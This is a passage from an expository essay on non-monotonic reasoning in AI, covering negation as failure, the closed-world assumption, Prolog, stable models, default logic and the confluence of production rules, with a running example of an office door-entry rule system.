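# Non-monotonic reasoning and the difficulty of predicting what an AI system will deduce

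## What makes reasoning non-monotonic?

Reasoning is non-monotonic when new information can remove a conclusion. This happens constantly in everyday reasoning but never in mathematical deduction, where a proved theorem still follows no matter what axioms are added later. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning in Human Affairs* (1988), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of a customer who orders a bird cage. The builder plans a top for it so that the bird can't fly away. Then the customer mentions that the bird is a penguin, and the builder no longer has that reason to add a top, although nothing the customer said earlier was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes such conclusions as tentative, because people draw them while reserving the right to take them back.

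Designers build many AI programs to reason non-monotonically because it lets them state rules briefly and lets the programs act on incomplete information. It also makes the programs harder to predict, because a program that draws a conclusion from a thousand facts may no longer draw it when given one more.

### Why a proof survives new axioms

Axioms are the statements that a reasoner starts from. Some are facts about particular things ("Turing is a human") and others are rules ("all humans are fallible"). Together, the axioms form a theory. A derivation, or proof, is a finite list of statements in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed step of inference. The last line is a conclusion of the theory, and the theory entails it.

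The Turing example comes from the *Micro-Planner Reference Manual* (Sussman and Winograd, 1972), the guide to an early programming language for AI. Sussman and Winograd's program derives that Turing is fallible, and they then add two facts, that Socrates is a human and that Socrates is a Greek. The derivation about Turing doesn't mention Socrates, so it is still valid after these additions.

That is the whole idea of monotonicity. Take a theory A and a larger theory B that contains every axiom of A and some others. Reasoning is monotonic if whatever follows from A also follows from B. In symbols, with ⊢ for "has as a conclusion" and ⊆ for "is contained in":

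if A ⊢ p and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ p.

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy gave two short arguments that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of axioms A also follows from any set B that contains A. The first is about proofs. Each line of a proof from A is either an axiom of A or follows from earlier lines. Every axiom of A is also an axiom of B, so the same proof works from B. The second is about models, where a model is any way things could be that makes all the axioms true. A entails p when p is true in every model of A. Adding axioms can only rule models out, so every model of B is also a model of A. This means p is true in every model of B, so B entails p.

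Marek and Nerode point out in their survey *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that a proof also uses only finitely many axioms, even when the theory has infinitely many. So anyone can check a classical conclusion by looking at the axioms in its proof and ignoring the rest of the theory, including anything added later, and this is why mathematics accumulates.

### Three rules for a door

Suppose that the entry system of an office building has three rules:

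- permit if employee and not suspended
- suspended if flagged and not cleared
- cleared if reviewed

The word "not" here means "not found". Under this rule, called negation as failure, the system treats "not suspended" as true when it has searched for a derivation of "suspended" and found none.

Suppose a system has one fact about a person, "employee". To derive "permit", it also needs "not suspended", so it tries to derive "suspended". The only rule for "suspended" requires "flagged", which is not among the facts, so the attempt fails and the system concludes "permit". If "flagged" is added, the system can derive "suspended" unless it can also derive "cleared". It can't derive "cleared" without "reviewed", which is not among the facts, so it concludes "suspended" and no longer concludes "permit". If "reviewed" is then added, the system derives "cleared", which blocks "suspended", and it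 concludes "permit" again.

| Facts | cleared | suspended | permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| employee | no | no | yes |
| employee, flagged | no | yes | no |
| employee, flagged, reviewed | yes | no | yes |

The answer went from yes to no and back to yes, although the theory only gained statements. The same thing happens in longer chains, since each exception can have exceptions of its own. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example about holiday resorts in which a program concludes that guests can swim at the beach, drops this conclusion when told that the resort is in an enclosed bay near a big city, and restores it when told that the bay is in British Columbia.

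If "not" has its ordinary logical meaning, the same rules never yield "permit", because that would require a proof of "not suspended", which the rules don't provide. From "employee" and the first rule, classical deduction gives only "permit or suspended", meaning that at least one holds. It gives the same result after "flagged" is added, and again after "reviewed" is added, because clearing a person blocks one route to suspension but the axioms don't rule out others. The conclusion stays the same as these facts are added, but it doesn't determine whether to open the door.

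A designer could add "not suspended" as an axiom. "Permit" would then follow classically, but no further information could remove it. Adding "flagged" would imply that the person had been cleared, since the second rule would otherwise make them suspended. Adding "not cleared" as well would make the axioms contradictory. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so "permit" would still be a theorem, and so would its negation.

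McCarthy's argument about proofs stops working for the entry system at the line "not suspended" in the derivation of "permit". That line is justified by the absence of any derivation of "suspended" in the whole theory, not by an axiom or the lines above it. If the same derivation is copied into a larger theory, "suspended" may be derivable there, and the line would then lose its justification.

### "Not found" and "no longer recorded"

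Reading "not" as "not found" is one source of non-monotonicity. The other is retraction, the withdrawal of something the system had recorded. Micro-Planner had both. Its operator THNOT attempts a goal, then fails if the goal succeeds and succeeds if the goal fails. Its operator THERASE deletes a statement from the database. Sussman and Winograd conceded that a function for erasing axioms seems strange to anyone who thinks of the database as a set of axioms. They proposed thinking of the database instead as the current state of the world, which changes.

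With THNOT, a conclusion can disappear even though the theory has grown, whereas THERASE shrinks the theory, so fewer things follow from it. Strictly, a deletion alone doesn't violate monotonicity, because the later theory doesn't contain the earlier one. Deletion becomes a problem when an addition triggers it. Micro-Planner let a programmer attach a procedure to a type of fact, and the interpreter ran that procedure whenever a fact of that type was added. The procedure could contain any operation in the language, including THERASE. From the outside, such a program looks just like the entry system, because adding a new fact can remove an old conclusion.

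The entry system would need a way to retract its results if it stored them. Suppose, to save time at the door, it recorded "permit" as soon as it derived that result. When "flagged" arrived, the record would be out of date, and it would stay there until some part of the program removed it.

### Rules with exceptions

Designers accept the drawbacks of non-monotonic reasoning because most useful rules have exceptions, and nobody can list them all. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In his example, a rowing boat can take people across a river provided that it has oars and rowlocks, that none of them are broken, and that they fit each other. A designer could add conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and somebody would still think of another. People instead assume that a boat will get them across unless they know of something that prevents it.

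People apply the same habit to puzzles. In "missionaries and cannibals", six people have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a solver who proposes walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either, and if the designer excludes bridges, the solver can propose a helicopter. To get the intended reading, a reasoner has to assume that the only relevant things are the ones mentioned. If someone adds a sentence saying there is a bridge a mile upstream, the reasoner has to drop that assumption, even though the sentence contradicts nothing in the original text.

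One could try to handle bridges and broken oars with probabilities. McCarthy replied that nobody can seriously assign a probability to there being a bridge in such a far-fetched situation, and that people settle on the normal reading before the odd possibilities even occur to them. His second point seems to me to hold even for a convinced probabilist, because a calculation needs a list of possibilities, and something has to produce that list.

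Marek and Nerode call a rule of inference safe if its conclusion holds in every situation in which its premises hold. The textbook rules of classical logic already generate every safe conclusion, so a reasoner who wants to conclude more has to use unsafe rules, whose conclusions can be false even when their premises are true. People use unsafe rules when they expect exceptions to be rare and have to decide before they know enough for a proof.

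### The frame problem

Exceptions to rules are one motive for non-monotonic reasoning, and change is the other. A planning program needs information about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the problem of specifying what stays the same without having to list, for every action, everything it leaves unchanged.

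A robot that moves blocks on a table can't use "block 1 is on block 2" as an axiom in classical logic, because the statement will stop being true and axioms are permanent. The axiom has to specify the state in which it holds, as in "block 1 is on block 2 in state S0", and each move produces a new state with a new label. If block 5 is on block 6 and the robot moves block 1, a person knows at once that block 5 is still on block 6, since nobody touched either of them. Classical deduction can't reach that conclusion until someone adds an axiom saying that moving one block leaves the others where they were. A domain with 20 kinds of action and 50 properties could need up to 1,000 such axioms, nearly all of them as obvious as "painting a block does not move it". Sussman and Winograd also complained that after ten moves, the program has to trace the position of block 5 back through the whole sequence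 of states.

Both sources of non-monotonicity avoid the need for axioms stating what an action leaves unchanged. Sussman and Winograd used deletion. To put X on Y, their program finds the object Z that X is on, erases "X is on Z", and records "X is on Y". Everything else in the database stays as it was. The alternative is a general rule that things remain as they were unless there is a derivation that they changed. Marek and Nerode note that this rule has to be non-monotonic, because something unrelated to the action may also have changed the world, and a report of that change would overturn the conclusion that things stayed the same.

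The two repairs fail in different ways. If the robot's database also records which blocks are above which, the programmer must ensure that moving a block deletes every "above" statement the move makes false. If the programmer forgets a deletion, the database keeps a false statement. A persistence rule requires no such deletions, but the robot will go on assuming a fact is true after a change that nobody reported has made it false.

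### From THNOT to the logics of 1980

Programs used non-monotonic reasoning before there was a theory of it. Carl Hewitt designed the language PLANNER, and Sussman and Winograd (1970) documented a working subset of it at MIT in the first *Micro-Planner Reference Manual*. McCarthy's note *Who did what in non-monotonic reasoning* (1984) dates the use of non-monotonic reasoning in AI at least to Micro-Planner's THNOT. It groups THNOT with the "not" of the later language Prolog, since both treat a proposition as false when an attempt to prove it fails. McCarthy added that both require the user to specify the attempt. In 1972 Erik Sandewall proposed an operator, "Unless", which holds for a statement when it cannot be proved from the axioms, and applied it to the frame problem. Hayes returned to that problem in a 1973 paper.

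Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, argued in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that logical systems could not serve as a basis for common sense. One of his reasons, which he gave under the heading "monotonicity", was that their axioms only permit further inferences: "Each added axiom means more theorems, none can disappear." His example was nearness. We would like to conclude that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C, but unrestricted use of this rule makes everything near everything else. Adding another axiom can't limit a classical system to three applications of the rule. Minsky thought logicians had never minded this because, unlike a developing intelligence, they work with systems that no one will later enlarge, and so they can choose axioms that permit only the conclusions they want.

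Minsky had also seen the attraction of PLANNER's approach. A program that has to cross a road can't wait for a proof that no car is coming, since there usually isn't one. In PLANNER, it can try to prove that a car *is* coming and cross if the attempt fails. Minsky described the attempt as limited, which means the program's conclusions depend on how far it searched as well as on the facts it has.

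Minsky saw monotonicity as a reason to look beyond logic, while others tried to change the logic. McCarthy wrote in 1988 that every formal logic before 1977 was monotonic, and that his own 1977 paper contained the first attempt at a non-monotonic one, though his account omits Sandewall's operator. Jon Doyle's "truth maintenance system", a program that keeps track of the reasons for its beliefs, followed in 1978. Three formal systems appeared in 1980: McCarthy's circumscription, the non-monotonic logic of Drew McDermott and Doyle, and Raymond Reiter's default logic, which adds to classical logic rules that apply unless something blocks them.

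McCarthy's method of circumscription shows how adding an axiom can remove a conclusion. It formalises the guess that the only things with a given property are those that must have it. Suppose the axioms make A, B and C blocks. Under circumscription, a conclusion follows if it holds in all the minimal models, the ones in which as few things as possible are blocks. A, B and C are the only blocks in these models, so it follows that there are no others. If we add the axiom that D is a block, this no longer follows. Classical logic is monotonic because every model of the larger theory is also a model of the smaller one. That is still true here, but a minimal model of the larger theory need not be a minimal model of the smaller one, so a conclusion that holds in all the smaller theory's minimal models may fail in the larger theory's.

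In *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, McDermott and Doyle developed a logic for programs that must act on incomplete information, make predictions, and revise them as observations come in. In this logic, new axioms can invalidate old theorems. They proved a completeness theorem for it and showed that its propositional part (the part without "all" and "some") is decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a given statement follows. Eight years later, McCarthy still considered none of the systems developed by then definitive.

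## How does a system draw conclusions from not finding something?

The entry system opens the door when it finds no derivation of "suspended". That description doesn't specify how long the system must search, what happens if the search never ends, or what to conclude when "suspended" itself depends on something else not being found. Researchers proposed several answers between 1977 and 1988, and for some sets of rules these answers lead to different conclusions about whether the door should open.

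### The closed-world assumption

Most databases list only what is true. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the example of an airline whose database has an entry for every flight and the cities it connects. A user who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight doesn't connect them, although nothing in the database rules out that it does. Reiter named the principle behind this the closed-world assumption and summed it up as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false".

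The formal version is about atoms, which are simple statements without "and", "or" or "not", such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver and Toulouse". For every atom that a theory T doesn't entail, the closed-world assumption adds the negation of that atom. With ¬ for "it is not the case that" and ⊬ for "does not have as a conclusion", the enlarged theory is

T together with ¬p for every atom p such that T ⊬ p.

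Everything after the additions to T is classical deduction. The non-monotonicity comes from the choice of what to add. If T gains an axiom that lets it entail p, then ¬p is no longer added, and any conclusion that needed ¬p can be lost.

Reiter gave the example of a small school with four teachers and three students. Teacher a teaches A and B, b teaches B, c teaches C, and d has no entries. Classical deduction can't name anyone who doesn't teach B, because the database contains no negative statements. The closed-world assumption gives c and d. Recording the same information classically would take eight negative facts alongside the four positive ones, and in most domains the ratio of negative to positive facts is far higher.

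Drawing conclusions from missing facts requires assuming complete knowledge. Reiter pointed out that if nobody knew whether a teaches C, it would be wrong to leave the fact out, because the omission would count as a "no". He thought most applications justify the assumption. In the entry system, it is justified for "flagged" only if every flag is in the database before the flagged person reaches the door.

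The assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the only axiom is "P(a) or P(b)". Neither P(a) nor P(b) follows from it, so the assumption adds "not P(a)" and "not P(b)", which together contradict the axiom. The door rules have the same problem when read classically, because they yield only "permit or suspended" and the assumption adds "not permit" and "not suspended". Reiter proved that this never happens with a consistent Horn theory. Such theories include every set of "head if body" rules without "not", but the permit rule contains "not", so his proof doesn't cover it.

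### Searching until the search ends

The condition "T does not entail p" is also difficult to check in practice. Apt and Bol (1994) point out in *Logic Programming and Negation* that no procedure can decide in general whether an atom has a proof, even for rules without "not". A search that has found nothing so far might still succeed later.

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) sets out the rule of inferring "not p" when every possible proof of p fails. A program can apply this rule only if the failure shows up after a finite number of steps, so the rule is also called negation as finite failure. The programming language Prolog uses a version of it. A Prolog program is a set of facts and rules, and its interpreter answers a query by working backwards from the query to the facts.

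Suppose that the facts are "employee" and "flagged", and that the query is "permit". The search goes like this:

1. The interpreter finds the rule for "permit" and replaces the query with that rule's conditions, "employee" and "not suspended".
2. "Employee" is a fact, so only "not suspended" remains.
3. The interpreter puts this goal aside and starts a separate search for "suspended". The rule for "suspended" has the conditions "flagged" and "not cleared".
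4. "Flagged" is a fact. To settle "not cleared", the interpreter starts another search, for "cleared".
5. The only rule for "cleared" requires "reviewed", which no fact or rule provides. The search for "cleared" ends in failure, so "not cleared" succeeds.
6. The search for "suspended" has no goals left, so "suspended" succeeds and "not suspended" fails.
7. No other rule yields "permit", so the query fails and the answer is no.

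This method works only if each inner search stops. Apt and Bol give the one-rule program "p if p", where searching for p leads back to searching for p. Neither p nor "not p" ever succeeds, although a person can see that nothing supports p. Longer circles are easy to write by accident. Suppose the office flags anyone who shares a badge with a flagged person, and Ann and Bob share a badge. The program then contains "Ann is flagged if Bob is flagged" and "Bob is flagged if Ann is flagged". If neither has a flag, the interpreter will look for Ann's flag, then Bob's, then Ann's again, and will never determine whether to let Ann in.

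Whether a search ends can depend on the order of the rules, since a Prolog interpreter tries them from top to bottom. Suppose a designer adds "cleared if not suspended" to the entry system, reasoning that a person who isn't suspended needs no further clearance. Let the facts be "employee", "flagged" and "reviewed". If the old rule "cleared if reviewed" comes before the new one, the search for "cleared" succeeds at once, "suspended" fails, and the system permits entry. If the new rule comes first, the search for "cleared" requires a search for "suspended", which requires another search for "cleared", and so on without end.

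The order of the conditions inside a rule also affects whether an interpreter finishes. In *Knowledge Representation with Logic Programs*, Brewka and Dix (1996) give a program about paths: x leads to z if there is a link from x to some y and y leads to z, everything leads to itself, and there is a link from a to b. When asked what leads to b, an interpreter that always works on the first condition finishes, but one that always works on the last condition keeps looking for ever longer paths and never finishes.

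A worse problem arises when "not" applies to a variable that has no value yet, because the search then ends with a wrong answer. Suppose Ann and Bob are employees, Bob is suspended, and the rule is "x may enter if x is not suspended and x is an employee". To answer "who may enter?", the interpreter first tests "x is not suspended" by searching for any x that is suspended. It finds Bob, so the test fails and it answers that nobody may enter. But the query "may Ann enter?" succeeds. Apt and Bol show the same fault in a program that defines a positive number as one that isn't zero. The general query fails, as if no number were positive, while a query about any particular number other than zero succeeds. They note that most Prolog systems would draw both conclusions, which means that Prolog is not sound.

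Brewka and Dix explain the mistake as a confusion between "some x is not suspended" and "no x is suspended". Clark avoided it by letting the interpreter select a negated goal only when the goal contains no variables. A query can then get stuck when only negated goals with variables remain, which is one form of "floundering". No general procedure can predict whether a program and query will flounder. A programmer can prevent floundering by ensuring that every variable in a rule or query occurs in at least one condition without "not", and by having the interpreter settle those conditions first.

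### From "if" to "if and only if"

Finite failure is a procedure, and Clark also described what the procedure computes. When a designer writes "permit if employee and not suspended" and no other rule for "permit", the designer usually means that there is no other way to get in. Clark's completion of a program states this explicitly. For rules without variables, the recipe that Brewka and Dix give is to combine all the rules with the same head into one rule whose conditions are alternatives, and then replace "if" with "if and only if". An atom that isn't the head of any rule becomes false. With "employee" as the only fact, the completion of the three door rules is:

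- permit if and only if employee and not suspended
- suspended if and only if flagged and not cleared
- cleared if and only if reviewed
- employee if and only if true
- flagged if and only if false
- reviewed if and only if false

"Not" now has its classical meaning. Since "flagged" is false, "suspended" is false, and therefore "permit" is true. Each step is ordinary deduction. If "flagged" is added as a fact, its line changes to "flagged if and only if true", and "not permit" follows instead.

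Deduction from any one completion is monotonic, but monotonicity can fail when the program grows. A new fact or rule replaces a line of the completion, so the larger program's completion doesn't contain the smaller one's. If the office starts admitting visitors under a rule "permit if visitor and escorted", the line "permit if and only if employee and not suspended", which excluded visitors, is replaced by "permit if and only if (employee and not suspended) or (visitor and escorted)".

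Clark showed that if a search for a proof of p fails after finitely many steps, the program's completion entails "not p". *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar and colleagues, 1983) proves the converse for Horn programs, whose rules contain no "not". If the completion of such a program entails "not p", then p is in the program's finite failure set, so a search for p that eventually gets round to every goal will fail in finitely many steps.

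They no longer agree in general once rules contain "not", and the completion itself can cause problems. The rule "p if not p" becomes "p if and only if not p", a contradiction from which everything follows. Circular rules like Ann and Bob's cause a less obvious problem. They become "Ann is flagged if and only if Bob is flagged", which is true if both have flags or if neither does, so the completion doesn't determine whether Ann may enter. Brewka and Dix consider this the wrong result for representing knowledge, since Ann could only get a flag through a rule that can never succeed.

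Melvin Fitting proposed a version of the completion with three truth values, where the third stands for queries whose search never ends. Kenneth Kunen then proved that, for programs without variables, Clark's procedure derives exactly what follows from this version, although Ann still doesn't get an answer.

### Stable models

*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) gave a definition under which atoms can't support one another in a circle. In *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, Lifschitz writes that similar ideas had also come from the philosopher Kit Fine, who wanted to describe negation in Prolog, and from Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux.

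The method is to guess the complete set of true atoms and then check the guess. Let S be the guess. S decides every "not" in the program, in two steps:

- If a rule has a condition "not q" and q is in S, delete the whole rule.
- In the rules that remain, delete the "not" conditions, since S makes them true.

The rules left over are the reduct of the program relative to S. They contain no "not", so starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears gives a single result. If that result is S, then S is a stable model.

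Suppose the three door rules are combined with the facts "employee" and "flagged", and the first guess is that the true atoms are "employee", "flagged" and "permit". "Suspended" and "cleared" are not in the guess, so no rule disappears, and the reduct contains "permit if employee" and "suspended if flagged". These rules yield "suspended", which is not in the guess, so the guess fails. If the guess is instead "employee", "flagged" and "suspended", the permit rule disappears, the remaining rules and facts yield exactly the guessed atoms, and the guess succeeds. This is the only stable model, and it matches the result of the Prolog search.

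The circular rules about Ann and Bob no longer allow a model in which both are flagged. If the guess includes both flags, the reduct still contains the two rules, but each rule needs the other person's flag before it can apply. The result therefore contains no flags, which doesn't match the guess. The only stable model is the one without flags, so Ann may enter.

The rule "cleared if not suspended" has a different effect. Let the facts be "employee" and "flagged", without "reviewed". A Prolog interpreter will now loop whatever the order of the rules. Only "suspended" and "cleared" occur after "not", so there are four cases to check:

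| Guess contains | Rules in the reduct | Atoms derived besides the facts | Can the guess be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspended only | suspended if flagged; cleared if reviewed | suspended | yes |
| cleared only | permit if employee; cleared if reviewed; cleared | cleared, permit | yes |
| both | cleared if reviewed | none | no |
| neither | permit if employee; suspended if flagged; cleared if reviewed; cleared | permit, suspended, cleared | no |

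There are two stable models. In one, the person is suspended because nobody has cleared them. In the other, the person is cleared because nobody has suspended them, and has a permit. Each is coherent, and the rules give no reason to prefer one over the other.

A designer now has to decide what counts as an answer. A sceptical consequence is true in every stable model, and a credulous consequence is true in at least one. "Employee" and "flagged" are sceptical consequences here. "Permit" and "suspended" are only credulous ones, and no stable model contains both. If the door opens only when "permit" is a sceptical consequence, it stays shut, though the system can't conclude that the person is suspended. If a credulous consequence is enough, the door opens, even though the rules support suspension just as well.

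Having several stable models can be useful. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules whose stable models are the solutions to a problem, and software searches for them. For example, there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and a program for this puzzle can have 92 stable models. For a yes-or-no question, though, a programmer would want exactly one model. Some programs, such as "p if not p", have none.

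### Leaving an atom undefined

In 1988 Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf proposed the well-founded semantics, which gives every program exactly one model but allows that model to leave atoms undefined. Brewka and Dix describe how to compute it by applying the reduct repeatedly. This works because a larger guess deletes more rules and so yields the same atoms or fewer. If the guess contains too few atoms, the result contains too many, and vice versa.

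For the door with the extra rule, we first guess that no atom is true. Every "not" condition then holds, and the rules yield "permit", "suspended" and "cleared" in addition to the two facts. This is an overestimate, so any atom outside it, such as "reviewed", is false. Next we use the overestimate as the guess. This eliminates every rule containing "not" and leaves only "employee" and "flagged". This is an underestimate, so both atoms are true. Using the underestimate as the guess gives the overestimate again, so further rounds change nothing. "Permit", "suspended" and "cleared" are undefined because they are in the overestimate but not the underestimate.

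Without the extra rule, the estimates become equal. The overestimate contains "permit" and "suspended", and using it as the guess removes the permit rule but keeps the rule for "suspended". The next result is "employee", "flagged" and "suspended". Further steps don't change it, so "permit" is false and no atom is undefined.

Brewka and Dix apply the well-founded semantics to a board game in which a player wins by leaving the opponent without a move. Their single rule is that a position is won if a player can move from it to a position that isn't won. Suppose the possible moves are from a to b, from b to a, and from b to c. There is no move from c, so c is lost. The player at b can move to c, so b is won. The only move from a is to b, which is won for the opponent, so a is lost. If Clark's procedure tries the move from b to a first, it never determines whether b is won, because the result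 for each position depends on the other. The well-founded semantics gives all three results.

If we add a move from c to d, position c is won, because d has no moves. Moving from b to c now loses, and the players can move between a and b forever. There are two stable models, one in which a is won and one in which b is won. The well-founded semantics leaves both positions undefined, so the new fact has changed "b is won" from true to undefined.

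Whatever is true in the well-founded model is true in every stable model, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the entry system also has the rules "write a log entry if permit" and "write a log entry if suspended". In each stable model of the extended door program, one of the two conditions is true, so "write a log entry" is a sceptical consequence. In the well-founded semantics, both conditions are undefined, so "write a log entry" is too. A person reasoning by cases would reach the stable-model conclusion that the system writes a log entry.

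### Default logic

In these programs, every rule has the form "head if body". In Reiter's default logic, a designer states what is certain in ordinary classical logic and adds the rules with exceptions as defaults. A default has the form

A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C

where A is the prerequisite, the Bs are the justifications, and C is the consequent. It licenses the conclusion C if A is among the reasoner's beliefs and each B is consistent with those beliefs, meaning that they don't entail its negation.

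*Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a handbook chapter by Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), uses the default "professor : teaches / teaches", meaning that professors normally teach. If the only fact is that Jones is a professor, nothing contradicts "Jones teaches", so the system concludes that she does. If the facts also include that Jones chairs her department and that no chair teaches, they contradict "Jones teaches", so the default doesn't apply and the system concludes that she doesn't teach.

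The difficult part is saying which beliefs the justifications have to be consistent with. Reiter called an acceptable set of beliefs an extension. It should contain the certain facts W, everything that follows from its members by classical logic, and the consequent of every default that applies. But a set can meet these three requirements, with no smaller part of it meeting them, and still contain unsupported beliefs. Suppose there are no facts and the only default has no prerequisite, the justification a, and the consequent b. A reasoner could believe "not a" and its logical consequences, even though nothing supports "not a". The default wouldn't apply, so the set would meet all three requirements. Dropping "not a" would make the default apply, and the reasoner would then have to add b, so no smaller part of the set would meet them.

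Reiter's solution works like the test for a stable model. Guess a set of beliefs E and use it only to check justifications. Discard the defaults that fail the check, and treat the others as ordinary rules of inference from A to C. Then derive everything that follows from W using these rules and classical logic. If the result, which Reiter wrote as Γ(E), is E again, then E is an extension:

E = Γ(E).

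The standard example is about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default says that Quakers are normally pacifists, and another says that Republicans normally are not:

- Quaker : pacifist / pacifist
- Republican : not pacifist / not pacifist

An extension can contain only the facts, the consequents of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from these, so again there are four guesses to check. If the guess includes neither that Nixon was a pacifist nor that he wasn't, both defaults apply and the result contains a contradiction, which the guess didn't. If the guess includes both, it is inconsistent, so neither default applies and the result contains only the facts and their logical consequences. If the guess includes only that he was a pacifist, the Republican default fails its check, the Quaker default applies, and the result matches the guess. Likewise, if the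 guess includes only that he was not a pacifist, only the Republican default applies and the result matches the guess.

So there are two extensions, and a sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. If "chairs don't teach" is a default instead of a certainty, the case of Professor Jones also has two extensions, one in which she teaches and one in which she doesn't. A designer who changes a strict rule to allow exceptions can therefore lose a conclusion that the strict rule supplied.

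A logic program can be translated into default logic by turning each "not" into a justification. The permit rule becomes "employee : not suspended / permit". The extensions of the translated program correspond to the stable models of the original, so the door example with the extra rule also has two extensions.

### A definition that refers to its own result

Reiter also described an extension as something that grows in stages from the certain facts. For defaults with a single justification, the stages are

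E₀ = W

The set Eᵢ₊₁ contains everything that follows classically from Eᵢ, together with the conclusion C of every default A : B / C for which Eᵢ entails A and E does not entail "not B".

The prerequisite A has to follow from Eᵢ, which contains what earlier stages have produced. But the test on B uses E, the union of all the stages, including later ones. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński note that this makes the description non-constructive. Nobody can compute E by carrying out the stages in order, because even the first stage may require E.

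Whether a rule applies depends on what isn't derivable, which in turn depends on which rules apply. Apt and Bol note that extending the closed-world assumption, finite failure and the completion to rules with "not" makes all three self-referential, and so potentially paradoxical. We can avoid the circularity in the three original door rules by settling "cleared" first, then "suspended", then "permit". Adding "cleared if not suspended" rules out this order, because "cleared" and "suspended" then depend on each other. In the Nixon example, the Quaker default applies unless "not pacifist" is derivable. That depends on whether the Republican default applies, which depends in turn on whether the Quaker default does, and the facts about Nixon don't determine which default to apply first.

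## What happens when a system can withdraw what it has recorded?

A logician can accept that the facts about Nixon permit two extensions, but a running program has to apply one rule or the other. The choice has lasting effects if rules can delete facts as well as add them, because one rule may delete a fact that another rule depends on.

### Rules that add and delete facts

A production system is a program with a working memory, which holds the facts currently on record, and a set of rules of the form "if condition, then action". An action can assert facts (add them to working memory) or retract them (delete them). Unlike a Prolog interpreter, a production system usually works forwards from its facts. Engineers wrote if-then rules for the expert systems of 1970 to 1985. According to the University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, these systems were meant to preserve experts'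 knowledge and replace the experts with programs.

A production system's interpreter repeatedly finds every rule whose condition holds in working memory, picks one and carries out its action. The policy for choosing among several applicable rules is called conflict resolution. "Not suspended" has a simpler meaning here than in Prolog. It holds if "suspended" isn't in working memory at that moment, and the interpreter doesn't search for a derivation.

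Suppose that an office runs its entry system on two rules:

- Rule A: if employee and not suspended, assert permit and retract flagged.
- Rule B: if flagged, assert suspended and retract employee.

Each rule is reasonable by itself. Rule A closes any open flag when it issues a permit, and rule B removes a flagged person from the staff list. Suppose working memory contains "employee" and "flagged", so both rules apply.

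| | A fires first | B fires first |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory at the start | employee, flagged | employee, flagged |
| Fact added | permit | suspended |
| Fact deleted | flagged | employee |
| Working memory at the end | employee, permit | flagged, suspended |
| Why the other rule can't fire | "flagged" is gone | "employee" is gone and "suspended" is present |

The two final states have no fact in common. (In both, the condition of the rule that fired is still true, so the interpreter also needs a convention that a rule doesn't fire again on the same facts.)

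The outcome therefore depends on conflict resolution. If the interpreter picks the rule with the most conditions, A fires and the person gets a permit. Another common policy is to pick the rule that matches the newest fact. Suppose the interpreter runs every night. A clerk records Ann as an employee in the morning and flags her in the afternoon, but enters the same two facts about Bob in the opposite order. That night, the system suspends Ann and gives Bob a permit.

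Network engineers have the same problem with rules about internet traffic. The IETF's *Problem Statement*, a slide from the body that sets internet standards, gives one rule that engineers get bronze service and another that John gets gold service. John is an engineer, and nobody has specified which rule has priority. According to the slide, his service "might change at 3am for no good reason". A restart could cause this by loading the rules in a different order.

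With the extra rule "cleared if not suspended", the door program has two stable models, and software can list both. A production system reaches one final state and stops. If that state is "employee, permit", working memory contains no record that the person ever had a flag.

### Termination and confluence

Baralis and Widom (1994), in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, studied rules of this kind in databases, where the rules run automatically after a user changes the data. They wanted to prove, before anyone installs a set of rules, that it terminates and is confluent. A set of rules terminates if processing always ends, whatever the database contains and whatever change started it. It is confluent if, for any given database and change, the final state is the same whichever applicable rule the interpreter picks at each step.

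Rules A and B terminate, since neither adds a fact that could make a rule apply again. They aren't confluent, as the table shows. The rules "if employee and no permit, assert permit" and "if permit, retract permit" don't terminate together. Once someone is an employee, the system keeps asserting and retracting the permit forever.

*A dynamic approach to termination analysis for active database rules* reports that commercial database systems prevented endless runs by putting a fixed limit on how many times rules could trigger further rules. This guarantees that processing stops, but it can also stop a run that would have finished correctly a few steps later. The paper proposes a limit that adjusts to how the rules have previously behaved on that database.

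Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein had developed tests for both properties in the early 1990s. They knew the problem from the Starburst database system, and *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes their remark that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer". Their static tests examine the text of the rules without running them.

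The termination test uses a graph in which each rule is a point, with an arrow from rule r to rule s if r's action might trigger s. If the graph has no cycle, processing must end, because every chain of rules triggering one another is finite. The confluence test checks whether pairs of rules commute, meaning that running them in either order always leads to the same state. To establish this, it checks that neither rule can make the other's condition true or false, or change what the other's action does. Rules A and B fail this test because A deletes the "flagged" that B needs.

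If every pair of rules commutes, the whole set is confluent. Baralis and Widom prove this in two steps. First, any two complete runs from the same starting point execute the same rules, since no rule can prevent another from firing. Second, runs that execute the same rules end in the same state, because swapping neighbouring steps can turn one run into the other without changing the result. A set of 40 rules has 780 pairs to check, and a new rule adds another 40.

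### Why the tests reject safe rules

These tests are conservative. Any set of rules that passes has the property, but some sets that have it fail. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein compared the data that one rule changes with the data that another rule mentions, without checking whether the particular values could ever matter.

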